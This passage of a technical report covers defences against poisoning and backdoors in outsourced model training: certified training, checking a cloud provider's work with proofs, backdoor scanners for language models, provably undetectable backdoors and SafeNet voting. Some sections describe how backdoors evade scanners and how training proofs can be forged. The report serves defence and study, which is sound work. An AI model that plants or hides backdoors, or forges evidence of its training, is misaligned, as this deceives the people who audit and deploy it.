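After one step the weight must be between 0.4575 and 0.525. At the next step, the gradients of the clean images are uncertain too, because they depend on the weights, and the interval usually widens. After training, the owner runs a test image through the network using the intervals. If the lowest possible score for "crack" is higher than the highest possible score for any other class, no permitted attack can change the answer.

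The limits are valid but often far too wide. The calculation assumes that the attacker can choose different images to replace for every weight, which no real attacker can do, and that every batch can contain the full number of poisoned records. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes over the data. The manufacturer's plan of thirty passes with batches of 100 is close to the worst case. The proof also holds only for fixed starting weights, a fixed order of the data and fixed training settings.

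| Task | Model | Size of training | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use, 2 million records | One hidden layer of 50 units | One pass, batches of up to 10,000 | A limit on the error even if an attacker can slightly change all 10,000 records in a batch |
| Handwritten digits, false labels | One linear layer on 32 numbers per image | Three passes, all 60,000 images in each batch | Weaker than partition voting at every number of false labels |
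| Normal or abnormal retinal scans | Two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units; only the dense layer trained | Two passes, batches of 6,000 | About 600 false labels before guaranteed accuracy falls to that of the model before fine-tuning |
| Steering angle from road images | PilotNet, a driving network; only its dense layers trained | Two passes, batches of 10,000 | A limit on the error that loosens quickly as the permitted label changes grow |

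The method's main advantage is speed. It usually less than doubles the training time, and on the digits it finished in seconds, while partition voting with 3,000 models took about 20 hours. It also works with an existing training procedure, although clipping must be added if an attacker may insert arbitrary records. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that its limits become too wide to be useful within a few training steps, especially when there are more than two classes. The manufacturer might still use it to fine-tune the last layer of a trusted network that separates cracked castings from all others.

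### Finding the worst attack exactly

The intervals can be tightened, but this takes more computing time. Sosnin and colleagues tested this on 128 points in two interlocking half-moons, allowing one false label and measuring the combined width of the intervals for all ten weights. Simple intervals gave a width of 339.7 in about two seconds. An exact description of the whole training run gave 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

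Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, extend the exact approach to cover testing as well as training, and write both as one optimisation problem. Each training record has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes the record and 0 otherwise, and these variables can add up to at most the permitted number of poisoned records. Equations link the records to the gradients, the gradients to the weights after each step, and the final weights to the number of errors on the test set. A solver then searches for the permitted changes that cause the most errors.

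While it runs, the solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack it has found and an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the two values are equal, the owner knows the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

The tests used models with a single linear layer on three small datasets, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads for each problem. The datasets were Iris (80 flowers for training), Diabetes (320 patients) and a new set of 100 half-moon points. On Diabetes, the solver found the most disruptive way to change 50 of the target values, which made the loss swing up and down instead of settling. On the half-moons, it proved the worst case for up to five false labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and more than a billion to choose six.

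Faster methods such as Abstract Gradient Training could not guarantee any correct test predictions in these experiments, because each record has a large influence when the training set is so small. Exact certification is therefore useful for checking how much other certificates understate a model's robustness, but it only works on datasets far smaller than the manufacturer's 100,000 images.

### Anti-backdoor learning

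Anti-backdoor learning, introduced in 2021, has no proven guarantee but works with ordinary networks. A trigger often makes a label unusually easy to learn. A model learns that blue paint means "scratch" sooner than it learns what a scratch looks like, so the loss on the poisoned images drops first. The software therefore sets aside the images with the lowest loss early in training, typically about 1% of the dataset. Later it trains the model to increase its loss on those images, to break the link between the trigger and the label.

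If 100 of the manufacturer's images are poisoned, at least 900 of the 1,000 that the software sets aside will be clean, probably pictures of very obvious faults. The method also fails if an attacker designs a trigger that the network learns slowly. It may be worth trying alongside screening, since it takes little more computation than normal training.

### Certified numbers and known attacks

On CIFAR-10, partition voting certifies half of the test images against nine inserted or deleted images, fewer than the 250 used in the backdoors that Tran and colleagues studied on the same dataset. For label changes alone, the certificate covers 392 changes, which is more than 250. The 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed to attack GPT-3.5-turbo also fall between these two limits.

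These comparisons are rough. An attack's size shows how many poisoned records were enough for one method against one model, and a better attack might need fewer. A certificate gives a number that is too small for any attack to succeed, even if the attacker knows everything about the training. The smallest number that would work lies between the two, and it differs between photographs and text. A median certificate also leaves half of the test images with less protection or none. The attackers poisoned single models trained on all the data, and a vote among models trained on separate groups of the data is harder to poison. If 90 poisoned images fall at random into 250 groups, about 76 groups receive at least one. Most of those receive only one, which may be too few to teach a model the trigger.

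Ghitu and Wicker tested voting against a real attack. They divided a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 groups and altered 10% of the dataset to make language models mention a target such as Tesla or Starbucks. The vote reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons with a single model, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. A certificate from 20 votes can cover at most ten records, so the vote helped against a much larger attack than it can be proven to withstand.

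### How far the proofs reach for language models

Ghitu and Wicker's largest certificates are for small language models that choose which software tool to use. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion weights, on each group. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, for a different valid tool call to win the copies' vote. The winning tool was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

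One answer took 150 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. With enough GPUs, the 500 models could run at the same time. Training only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times as fast, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Longer answers are harder to certify because the models vote on each token in turn, and one changed token can alter everything that follows. With 20 groups of preference data and models of one to four billion weights, a plain vote guaranteed that about the first six tokens, on average, would stay the same if one record was poisoned. With nine poisoned records, the average was less than one token. Proving that a model will not produce one specific harmful text is easier, and those guarantees reached 20 tokens or more.

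These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. If someone poisoned the original model's training text, as Hu and colleagues did in their experiments, all 500 copies inherit the backdoor and vote for its output. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

Partition voting on the original training text would require impractically small models. Certifying a model against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would take at least 500 groups. Their largest model had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, so each group would have about 520 million tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, one five-hundredth of the size.

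## Checking the cloud's work and the model it returns

Training methods that limit the effect of poisoned data only work if the cloud company runs them as agreed. A dishonest company could skip half of the manufacturer's 30,000 training steps, train on different images or plant a backdoor. Attestation from a TEE shows which software ran, but an ordinary rented machine cannot provide it. Without attestation, the manufacturer has to check the training run another way and inspect the returned model.

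### Repeating the training elsewhere

The most direct check is to repeat the training on a machine that the cloud company does not control. The manufacturer first fixes everything that affects the result, including the starting weights, the settings and the seed (a number from which the software derives all its random choices). The cloud company sends a hash of its final weights, and the manufacturer checks whether the weights from the second run have the same hash.

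On ordinary GPUs the hashes usually differ even if everyone is honest, because a GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, since rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that making training exactly repeatable slowed a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%.

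If training is exactly repeatable, changing even one label should produce a different hash. However, the check requires a second training run, and unless the manufacturer has a suitable machine of its own, a second company will be able to read the images.

The manufacturer can reduce the computation needed by repeating only a sample of the training run. Suppose the cloud company saves the weights every 100 steps and immediately sends the manufacturer a hash of each saved file, or checkpoint. This divides the run into 300 segments. The manufacturer later picks 30 at random, repeats each from its opening checkpoint and compares the results. A company that faked half the segments would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection, but one that tampered with a single segment would escape 90% of the time. Sampling is much less reliable against sabotage than against widespread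 faking, because one segment processes 10,000 images and a few dozen poisoned records can be enough for a backdoor.

### Proof-of-learning and its weak point

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a formal scheme. The server logs its checkpoints, the images in every batch, hashes of those images and the training settings. It then signs the log so that it cannot change its account later.

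The verifier first checks that the starting weights look like a random draw from the agreed distribution. If training began from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own. For each pass over the data, the verifier then repeats the segments in which the weights moved furthest, and accepts a segment if

distance(recomputed weights, reported weights) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between machines. Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest movements between checkpoints because honest training mostly takes small steps, and a forger who invents checkpoints is likely to leave a large jump between some of them.

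Checking one segment per pass would take the manufacturer 3,000 steps, a tenth of the original training. If the model is a ResNet-50, each checkpoint takes about 100 MB of storage, and all 300 take about 30 GB. The checks would also use about 96% of the images at least once. That doesn't matter if the manufacturer does the checking, but an outside auditor would have to see almost the whole dataset.

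Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training. Later attacks undermined this claim, and the tolerance is an obvious target. A forger can invent many checkpoints, each less than δ from the last, and choose images that hardly change the weights. The recomputed weights then stay close to the reported ones, although no real training led from one checkpoint to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argues that the scheme is weaker than the earlier attacks suggested.

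The manufacturer is better placed than a verifier who must trust the server's account of the data. It supplied the images, so it can reject any batch whose hashes do not match, and it can dictate the starting weights and the order of the images. But a server that knows the verifier checks only the largest weight changes can tamper during the smaller ones. It can also push the weights by almost δ in the same direction in every segment, for a total of nearly 300δ. Exact repeatability prevents this drift because it allows a tolerance of zero.

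### Proving which data the server used

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use the term proof-of-training-data for any procedure by which a trainer (here, the cloud server) convinces a verifier that it trained a model on particular data. In their procedure, the server commits to its random seed before training, so it cannot try many seeds and keep the one that suits it best.

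Their second tool relies on the fact that a model tends to fit examples unusually well for a short time after training on them. Suppose the average loss at a checkpoint is 0.21 on the images the server reports having just used, and 0.30 on similar images it has not used yet. The gap suggests that the server did use the first group. If there is no gap, it may have trained on something else. The verifier only has to run the images through saved checkpoints, which takes less work than repeating the training.

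Choi and colleagues' procedures caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. It is harder to prove that the server used no data beyond the listed images. If it added 100 images of painted cracks to a training segment of 10,000 images, the gap for the listed images would probably look normal. The manufacturer would have to rerun that segment to detect the addition.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

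A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a server multiplies two matrices, *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It claims that the product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier picks a random list of numbers *r*, say (2, 3), and computes:

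1. *B* × *r* = (28, 38)
2. *A* × (28, 38) = (104, 236)
3. *C* × *r* = (104, 239)

The last two results should match but don't, so the server's product is wrong (51 should be 50). Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion individual multiplications, while this check takes three million.

Training proofs apply a related test to every part of a training step. The server commits to the data and the weights, and expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so checking a false equation at one random point, out of roughly 2²⁵⁴, will almost certainly expose it. For functions that are not polynomials, such as softmax, the server proves that its results appear in a public table.

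*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the resources its system needs with those needed by earlier systems, including ZKAudit and Kaizen. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that steps of fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, were carried out correctly.

| System | What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to create the proof |
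|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step of an image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one example | 13 billion | 249 seconds, plus 554 for the commitments |
| Liang and colleagues | A test score of the finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus roughly half an hour for the commitment |

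The largest model in a zero-knowledge training proof by late 2026 had 13 billion weights, but the proof covered a single step that changed only the small added matrices. For ordinary training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system for image networks with tens of millions of weights. Liang and colleagues' 13-billion-weight result adds up separately timed parts of an evaluation. It leaves out gradients and weight updates, so it is not a proof of training in this sense. In their scheme, the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them.

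At Kaizen's speed, proving the manufacturer's 30,000 training steps would take about ten months, even for a network with less than half as many weights as ResNet-50. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the work in such proofs grows with the number of steps. Proving fine-tuning is more practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 16.8 seconds per step with its smaller added matrices, so 10,000 steps would take about two days. A laptop checked the final proof in under 0.2 seconds.

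These systems also prove calculations done in whole numbers, while GPUs normally train with rounded fractions. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note, the proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one an ordinary GPU performs. They propose proving randomly chosen steps of the GPU's actual arithmetic, backed by devices that record traffic between the machines. They estimate that this would slow training by less than 10% and that a working prototype would take about three years to build.

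A valid proof makes it almost impossible for a server to cheat on the steps it covers, provided the verifier knows the agreed data, settings and seed. The server that creates the proof can still see the images, so the secrecy applies mainly to outsiders. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how ZKAudit lets auditors ask further questions about the committed data and model after training, which would suit a customer who wants assurance but isn't allowed to see the manufacturer's images.

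### Reconstructing a trigger

None of these checks is any use if the server kept no records, and a proof of correct training says nothing about poison in the dataset. The manufacturer can also search the finished model for a backdoor. For an image classifier, software can look for the smallest patch that makes the model give a chosen answer:

minimise: loss for the chosen answer on patched images + λ × size of the patch

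The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The software repeats the search for each of the labels "crack", "pore" and "scratch". If it takes a patch of 900 pixels to make the model label other faults "pore" but only 40 pixels to make it label them "scratch", the smaller patch may be a trigger.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain that searches of this kind may work for classifiers with few classes but struggle with language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Their Microsoft team built a scanner that gets the model itself to narrow the search:

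1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples they learned from, including the trigger.
2. It finds pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions. A trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and very different from normal, while the words of the question pay little attention to it inside the model.
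4. It keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed hateful phrase after a trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it detected 83% of the backdoored models, compared with 77% for BAIT, a scanner that reconstructs the attacker's intended output, and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given that output in advance.

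The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a type of backdoor that activates only when one phrase appears in the system's instructions and another in the user's message.

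A trigger can also be a topic or tone rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 outputs that the model produced without a question was related to the backdoor, so the scanner's first step would have found very little.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a model available only through an online service. The company has not tested it on models that process images, which rules it out for the fault classifier. The scanner could check a language model that the manufacturer had fine-tuned on its inspection notes.

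### Evidence in the activations and weights

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, without needing examples of the trigger. They ranked a bad case above a good one more than 99% of the time. Because they detect a backdoor as it activates, they work better as an alarm during use than as a test beforehand.

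Another method, from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), looks for traces of the trigger in a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. On two small language models, it identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When an attacker who knew the method kept part of the model unchanged during training and filled that part with noise, the method's success rate fell to 0 of 16. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight models filled with noise.

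Knowing a backdoor's harmful behaviour does not guarantee finding its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners cannot remove this limit entirely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that a malicious trainer can give any model a backdoor that nobody can find by testing the model's answers. The construction uses digital signatures. For example, an attacker could make a signature with a private key and encode it in tiny changes to an image's pixels. The altered model checks every image for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model.

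A tester would have to forge a signature to find an image on which the two models differ. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time and sees only the model's answers. Someone who opens the model file might notice the signature check. A manufacturer that ordered a standard ResNet-50 would have grounds to reject a model with additional layers or code.

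A second result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to certain models that first transform the input with random numbers and then train only on the results. The attacker draws those random numbers from a distribution that looks normal but contains a hidden pattern. To tell this distribution from a normal one, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The attacker needs to control only the randomness, and can use exactly the agreed data and algorithm.

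That second proof does not extend to ordinary deep networks such as ResNet-50, but that does not mean they are safe. The manufacturer has good reason to choose the seed itself and check that the server used it, because a server that does not control the randomness cannot carry out this particular attack.

### Repairing a suspect model

Further training on clean data is the easiest repair to try, but it can fail because clean data rarely contains the trigger. In logistic regression, each step changes a weight in proportion to its input. If one input measures blue paint and no clean image contains any, that input is always zero, so the weight that makes the model label painted cracks "scratch" never changes. The features of a deep network overlap more, so clean training may disturb a backdoor by accident. This may be why results vary so much. Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated one of Souly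 and colleagues' backdoors, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived a full course of clean training.

Training that improves the model may also leave the backdoor intact. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), poisoning made coding agents worse at their normal work. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, restored their performance without weakening the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which adversarial training, meant to remove bad behaviour, made backdoors harder to detect.

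Repair works better when the defender can guess the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains a backdoored language model to output its trigger, then fine-tunes it to give harmless answers when that trigger appears. Across five types of backdoor, this method reduced the attack success rate by 73% on average. A backdoor that had always worked might still work about a quarter of the time, which is too often for a safety inspection.

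Pruning removes neurons that seem to be involved in the backdoor, typically those that barely activate on clean inputs but activate strongly when the trigger is present. The manufacturer risks losing neurons that recognise rare cracks, because they barely activate on most images too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate backdoors in language models. After any repair, the owner should therefore test both the trigger it found and variations of it.

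Retraining from scratch on another company's machines removes any backdoor that the first server added, because none of the old weights remain. But if the backdoor came from poisoned records, the new model will learn it too unless the manufacturer removes those records first. If the manufacturer started from a public model, it also needs a different starting model. Retraining a classifier of this size takes only one more run, so repair makes sense mainly for models that are too expensive to train twice.

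### An acceptance procedure for the fault classifier

Before the upload, the manufacturer sets aside 10,000 randomly chosen images for testing. It fixes the starting weights, seed and image order, and requires a checkpoint and its hash every 100 steps. The manufacturer runs the following tests on the returned model before any plant uses it. The numerical limits are examples that its engineers should adjust according to how dangerous a missed crack would be.

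| Test | What the manufacturer does | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|
| File | Compares the layers with the agreed design and scans the file for malware before loading it | Unexpected layers or executable code |
| Training | Repeats all 300 segments on a machine outside the cloud company's control | A missing checkpoint, or a larger difference than two honest runs produce |
| Accuracy | Tests the 10,000 images separately for each fault, plant and mould | More than 1% of cracks missed overall, or an unexplained cluster of misses from one plant or mould |
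| Physical marks | Photographs 300 cracked castings without marks, then with paint, chalk, tape or stickers beside the crack | Any mark that changes more than three answers from "crack" to "scratch" |
| Trigger reconstruction | Searches for the smallest patch that produces each class | A small patch that turns most cracks into "scratch", until someone can explain it |
| Trial in one plant | Has inspectors recheck every part the model calls "scratch" for a month | More cracks among those parts than the accuracy test predicted |

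The manufacturer should repeat the whole run because sampling could miss a single tampered segment. Comparing one segment at a time keeps small rounding differences from building up over 30,000 steps. If the repeat has to run on different hardware, the manufacturer can measure the normal difference between untampered runs beforehand.

The test with physical marks is very sensitive if someone guesses the right mark. If blue paint made the model miss just 1% of cracks, testing 300 castings would have only about a 5% chance of showing no failures. A backdoor that works most of the time would be obvious. The manufacturer should test several colours and positions, since a trigger may not work everywhere in the picture.

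If a test fails, the repeated run can help find the cause. A backdoor that appears in the cloud company's model but not in the model from the repeated run suggests a problem on the server. If both models have it, the dataset or the starting weights are the more likely source, and the manufacturer should recheck the records before training again. It should keep the failed model and its checkpoints as evidence.

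A pass doesn't rule out a backdoor in the model. The repeat confirms that the server followed instructions, but it also reproduces anything the model learned from a bribed labeller. The mark tests cover only the triggers someone thought to try. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that defenders cannot find a good backdoor unless they know what the attacker wants, partly because models contain many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. The manufacturer at least knows which mistake it fears most, so after the trial it can keep having inspectors recheck a random sample of the parts that the model labels "scratch". A pass also doesn't rule out that the cloud company has kept a copy of the images.

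## Finding poison in data that no one else may read

Encryption hides a dataset from inspectors as well as thieves. A single company can screen its records before it encrypts them. But suppose the manufacturer's five plants are separate companies, each with 20,000 labelled images. They want to train one model on all 100,000, but none will show its images to the others. If one company has deliberately mislabelled painted cracks as scratches, the other four cannot look for the false labels.

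Training with MPC does not stop this attack. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) trained a model under MPC to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using data from 20 owners. One owner added 100 images of a 1, each with a white pixel in the corner and the label "7". The servers did the agreed calculation correctly, on data that none of them could read. The trained model still classified all 100 test images with that pixel as 7s, while its accuracy on normal images stayed at about 99%.

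Servers can cause the same harm. Chaudhari and colleagues cite research in which malicious parties could plant a backdoor in a simple classifier when the protocol was designed for parties that are honest but curious. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) is about attacks on the same kind of protocol.

### Screening inside a TEE

A program can check records that people are not allowed to read. The five companies could agree on a screening program, read its code and calculate its measurement. Each company's key service would release that company's data keys only to a TEE running that program. The program would decrypt all 100,000 images, run the usual screening tools on them and delete everything except a short report.

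Chen and colleagues, who built Citadel++, assume that TEEs can check whether a dataset is trustworthy and useful without revealing it. They cite PraaS, an earlier system by three of them that uses Intel's SGX to prove properties of data. Running this check in a TEE should add little overhead compared with an ordinary machine.

Deciding what to do with the flagged images is harder. With 100 poisoned images in the dataset, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag mostly clean images, and anyone who reviewed them would see other companies' data. Returning each flagged image to the company that supplied it would not help, because the dishonest company would say its labels were correct.

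The program could instead report only how many images it flagged from each company. The four honest companies would have about 200 flags each, and the dishonest one would have about 289, made up of 199 false alarms and 90 poisoned images. Chance alone would rarely move a count of 200 by more than 30 or 40, so the companies would know whom to question. They could then have an independent inspector look at only those 289 images. The comparison is fair only if the filter raises about as many false alarms at every company. A plant with an old camera or unusual castings might have 289 flags without any poisoned images.

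Even a short report can leak information. If the program tells each company which of its images nearly match someone else's, a company could submit a photograph of a rival's casting to find out whether the rival's dataset contains a similar image. The companies should fix the form of the report in advance and limit how often anyone can run the program. An attacker who breaks the TEE would get all five datasets.

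### Proving that hidden records are well formed

Companies that do not trust TEEs can still check simple properties of hidden data. *Helen* (Zheng, Popa and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that lets several organisations train a linear model together even if all but one of them are malicious. Two large North American banks had told the researchers that they wanted to detect money laundering together but would not rely on a competitor's good behaviour to protect their data.

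Each participant in Helen commits to encrypted summaries of its data and gives zero-knowledge proofs that it uses the same summaries throughout. This stops a dishonest participant from switching datasets halfway through or passing off someone else's encrypted data as its own, but not from choosing a bad dataset at the start. Zheng and colleagues state that Helen does not prevent poisoning, because no protocol can force a participant to supply true data. They suggest adding other defences, such as checking before training that inputs lie within certain intervals.

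One way to prove that a hidden pixel value *x* is between 0 and 255 is to split it into eight hidden bits:

*x* = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … + 128*b*₇

Without revealing *x*, the owner proves that this equation holds and that *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0 for every bit *b*, which is true only if *b* is 0 or 1.

This stops a crude but powerful attack. In logistic regression, the change to each weight is proportional to its input's value. If a company could secretly enter a pixel value of 100,000, that pixel could change its weight almost 400 times as much as a white pixel with the same error. In unencrypted data, someone would notice such a value at once, but under MPC it looks as random as any other.

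A painted crack labelled "scratch" passes the check, because blue paint has ordinary pixel values and "scratch" is a permitted label. A check on the mix of labels would probably miss it too. If 3,000 of a company's 20,000 images show cracks and the company relabels 100 of them, the share labelled "crack" falls from 15% to 14.5%, and the shares at honest plants probably differ by more than that.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest cross-validation during training to identify participants whose data isn't useful. This would expose a company that submitted random labels. But if a company submitted 19,900 good images and 100 poisoned ones, its data would still be useful, and removing it would probably make the model less accurate. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) cite two newer systems for checking hidden inputs, HOLMES and ACORN (both 2023), but say that such checks cannot prevent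 all forms of poisoning.

### SafeNet: one vote per company

SafeNet limits the damage a dishonest company can do, and nobody has to find the poison. Each company trains a model on its own readable data, then secret-shares the model and a small set of validation images among the MPC servers. The servers test every model on the combined validation images and exclude any whose accuracy is below an agreed threshold. To classify a new casting, they run it through the remaining models under MPC and return the most common answer.

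The threshold removes useless models, but a backdoored model that works well on normal images will pass. The vote protects against the backdoor. As in partition voting, each poisoned record can affect only one model, but here a company that poisons its entire dataset, or submits any model it likes, still has only one vote. The vote does not depend on detecting backdoors, so it also protects against the undetectable ones that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

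Suppose the fifth company's model calls every painted crack a scratch. The number of dishonest companies that a result can withstand is

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded up, minus 1

| Painted casting | Four honest models | Dishonest model | Result | Dishonest companies it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear crack | crack, crack, crack, crack | scratch | crack, 4 to 1 | 1 |
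| Fine crack | crack, crack, crack, scratch | scratch | crack, 3 to 2 | 0 |
| Very fine crack | crack, crack, pore, scratch | scratch | tie between crack and scratch | 0 |

If at most one company is dishonest, the 4-to-1 result is the same as it would have been if all five were honest. The 3-to-2 result is also correct, but nobody can rely on it, because one dishonest "crack" vote could have decided it. In the last row, the honest companies' models disagree so much that the dishonest company can force a tie. As in partition voting, ties should count as "crack".

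Chaudhari and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the vote as a whole. It applies to *t* dishonest owners out of *m* if every honest model's error rate is below

(*m* − 2*t*) / (2 × (*m* − *t*))

With one dishonest company out of five, the limit is 3/8, or 37.5%. Staying below it only ensures that fewer than half of the votes are wrong on average. If the dishonest model is always wrong and each honest one is wrong 37.5% of the time, at least three of the four honest models are right for only 52% of castings. With an honest error rate of 10%, the figure is 94.8%, compared with 99.1% for a majority of five honest models. The guarantee also depends on honest models making their mistakes independently, but models trained on similar photographs will often miss the same hairline cracks.

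### How SafeNet performed

Chaudhari and colleagues tested SafeNet on five datasets and with four kinds of MPC: two or three honest-but-curious servers, and three or four servers of which one may be malicious.

| Dataset | Owners | Accuracy of one owner's model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 20 | 80.05% | 89.48% |
| Adult, income from census data | 20 | 77.32% | 81.41% |
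| Fashion, pictures of clothes | 10 | 71.68% | 83.26% |
| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | 10 | 54.03% | 62.76% |
| EMNIST, handwriting divided by writer | 100 | 54.05% | 79.19% |

On CIFAR-10, a single model trained on everyone's data reached 65% accuracy, about two percentage points higher than voting. Voting classified only 51.9% of test images correctly with a guarantee against one dishonest owner out of ten, and 39.8% with a guarantee against two.

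The vote worked well against backdoors. In the test with 1s and 7s, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% and stayed there with up to nine dishonest owners out of 20. On Fashion, one dishonest owner out of ten had a success rate of 100% against ordinary MPC training and 0% against SafeNet. The vote was weaker when the attacker chose images of clothes that were already hard to classify. One dishonest owner succeeded on 32% of these images with the largest network and on up to 46% with smaller ones. Some of them would probably have been misclassified even without poison.

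SafeNet is also much faster than ordinary MPC training, because the owners train their models outside MPC. For the largest Fashion network and four servers, ordinary MPC training took 1,392 seconds for each pass over the data, while SafeNet took 356 seconds in total. The published speedup of 39 times assumes ten passes, and with the manufacturer's thirty it would be about 117 times. These times leave out the owners' own training, for which each company needs a suitable computer or a rented one that it trusts. When two of the ten owners left their training to the MPC servers, SafeNet was still 1.82 times as fast as the ordinary method.

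SafeNet's predictions are slower because the servers have to run every model. A prediction took 26 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.5 for a single model. If all the owners start from the same trustworthy public network and retrain only its last layer, the servers can run the shared part once. SafeNet then took 1.62 times as long as a single model.

### When the companies make different things

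SafeNet works badly when the owners hold very different data. In an extreme test on the Fashion dataset, where the mix of classes differed sharply between owners, the models' average validation accuracy fell to 17% and the protection against poisoning broke down. Chaudhari and colleagues recommend against using it in such cases. The companies can at least see the low accuracy before spending much on MPC.

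This could easily affect the five companies. If only one of them casts brake discs, only its model has learned what a cracked disc looks like. The other four models could outvote it, or the accuracy threshold could exclude it. If that company is the dishonest one, the other models have learned too little about brake discs to correct its model. A single model trained on all the companies' images would handle the variety better, but it would also learn from any poisoned images among them.

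Federated learning is another option, but Chaudhari and colleagues object that its defences against dishonest data owners are often heuristic, and that some have to inspect each owner's model updates, which can reveal information about the data. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) also tries to combine privacy with resistance to misbehaving participants.

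### UTrace: finding the company behind a wrong answer

If the companies train one model on all their data, some poison may get through. UTrace, whose authors include two of SafeNet's, helps them find its source after someone notices a wrong answer, such as a painted crack that the model called a scratch. The software calculates the gradient that would make the model more confident in that wrong answer. It then compares its direction with the gradient that each training record produced at several saved checkpoints:

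record's score = sum over the checkpoints of (step size × cosine between the two gradients)

A high score means that training on the record pushed the model towards the mistake. Each company's score is the average of its highest-scoring records (32 of them in the CIFAR-10 tests), because averaging all its records would hide the poison. Ignoring step sizes, suppose 100 of a company's 20,000 records have a similarity of 0.9 to the wrong answer and the rest have none. The overall average is 0.0045, but the average of the top 32 is 0.9. UTrace reports only the companies' scores, because scores for individual records could reveal what was in the dataset.

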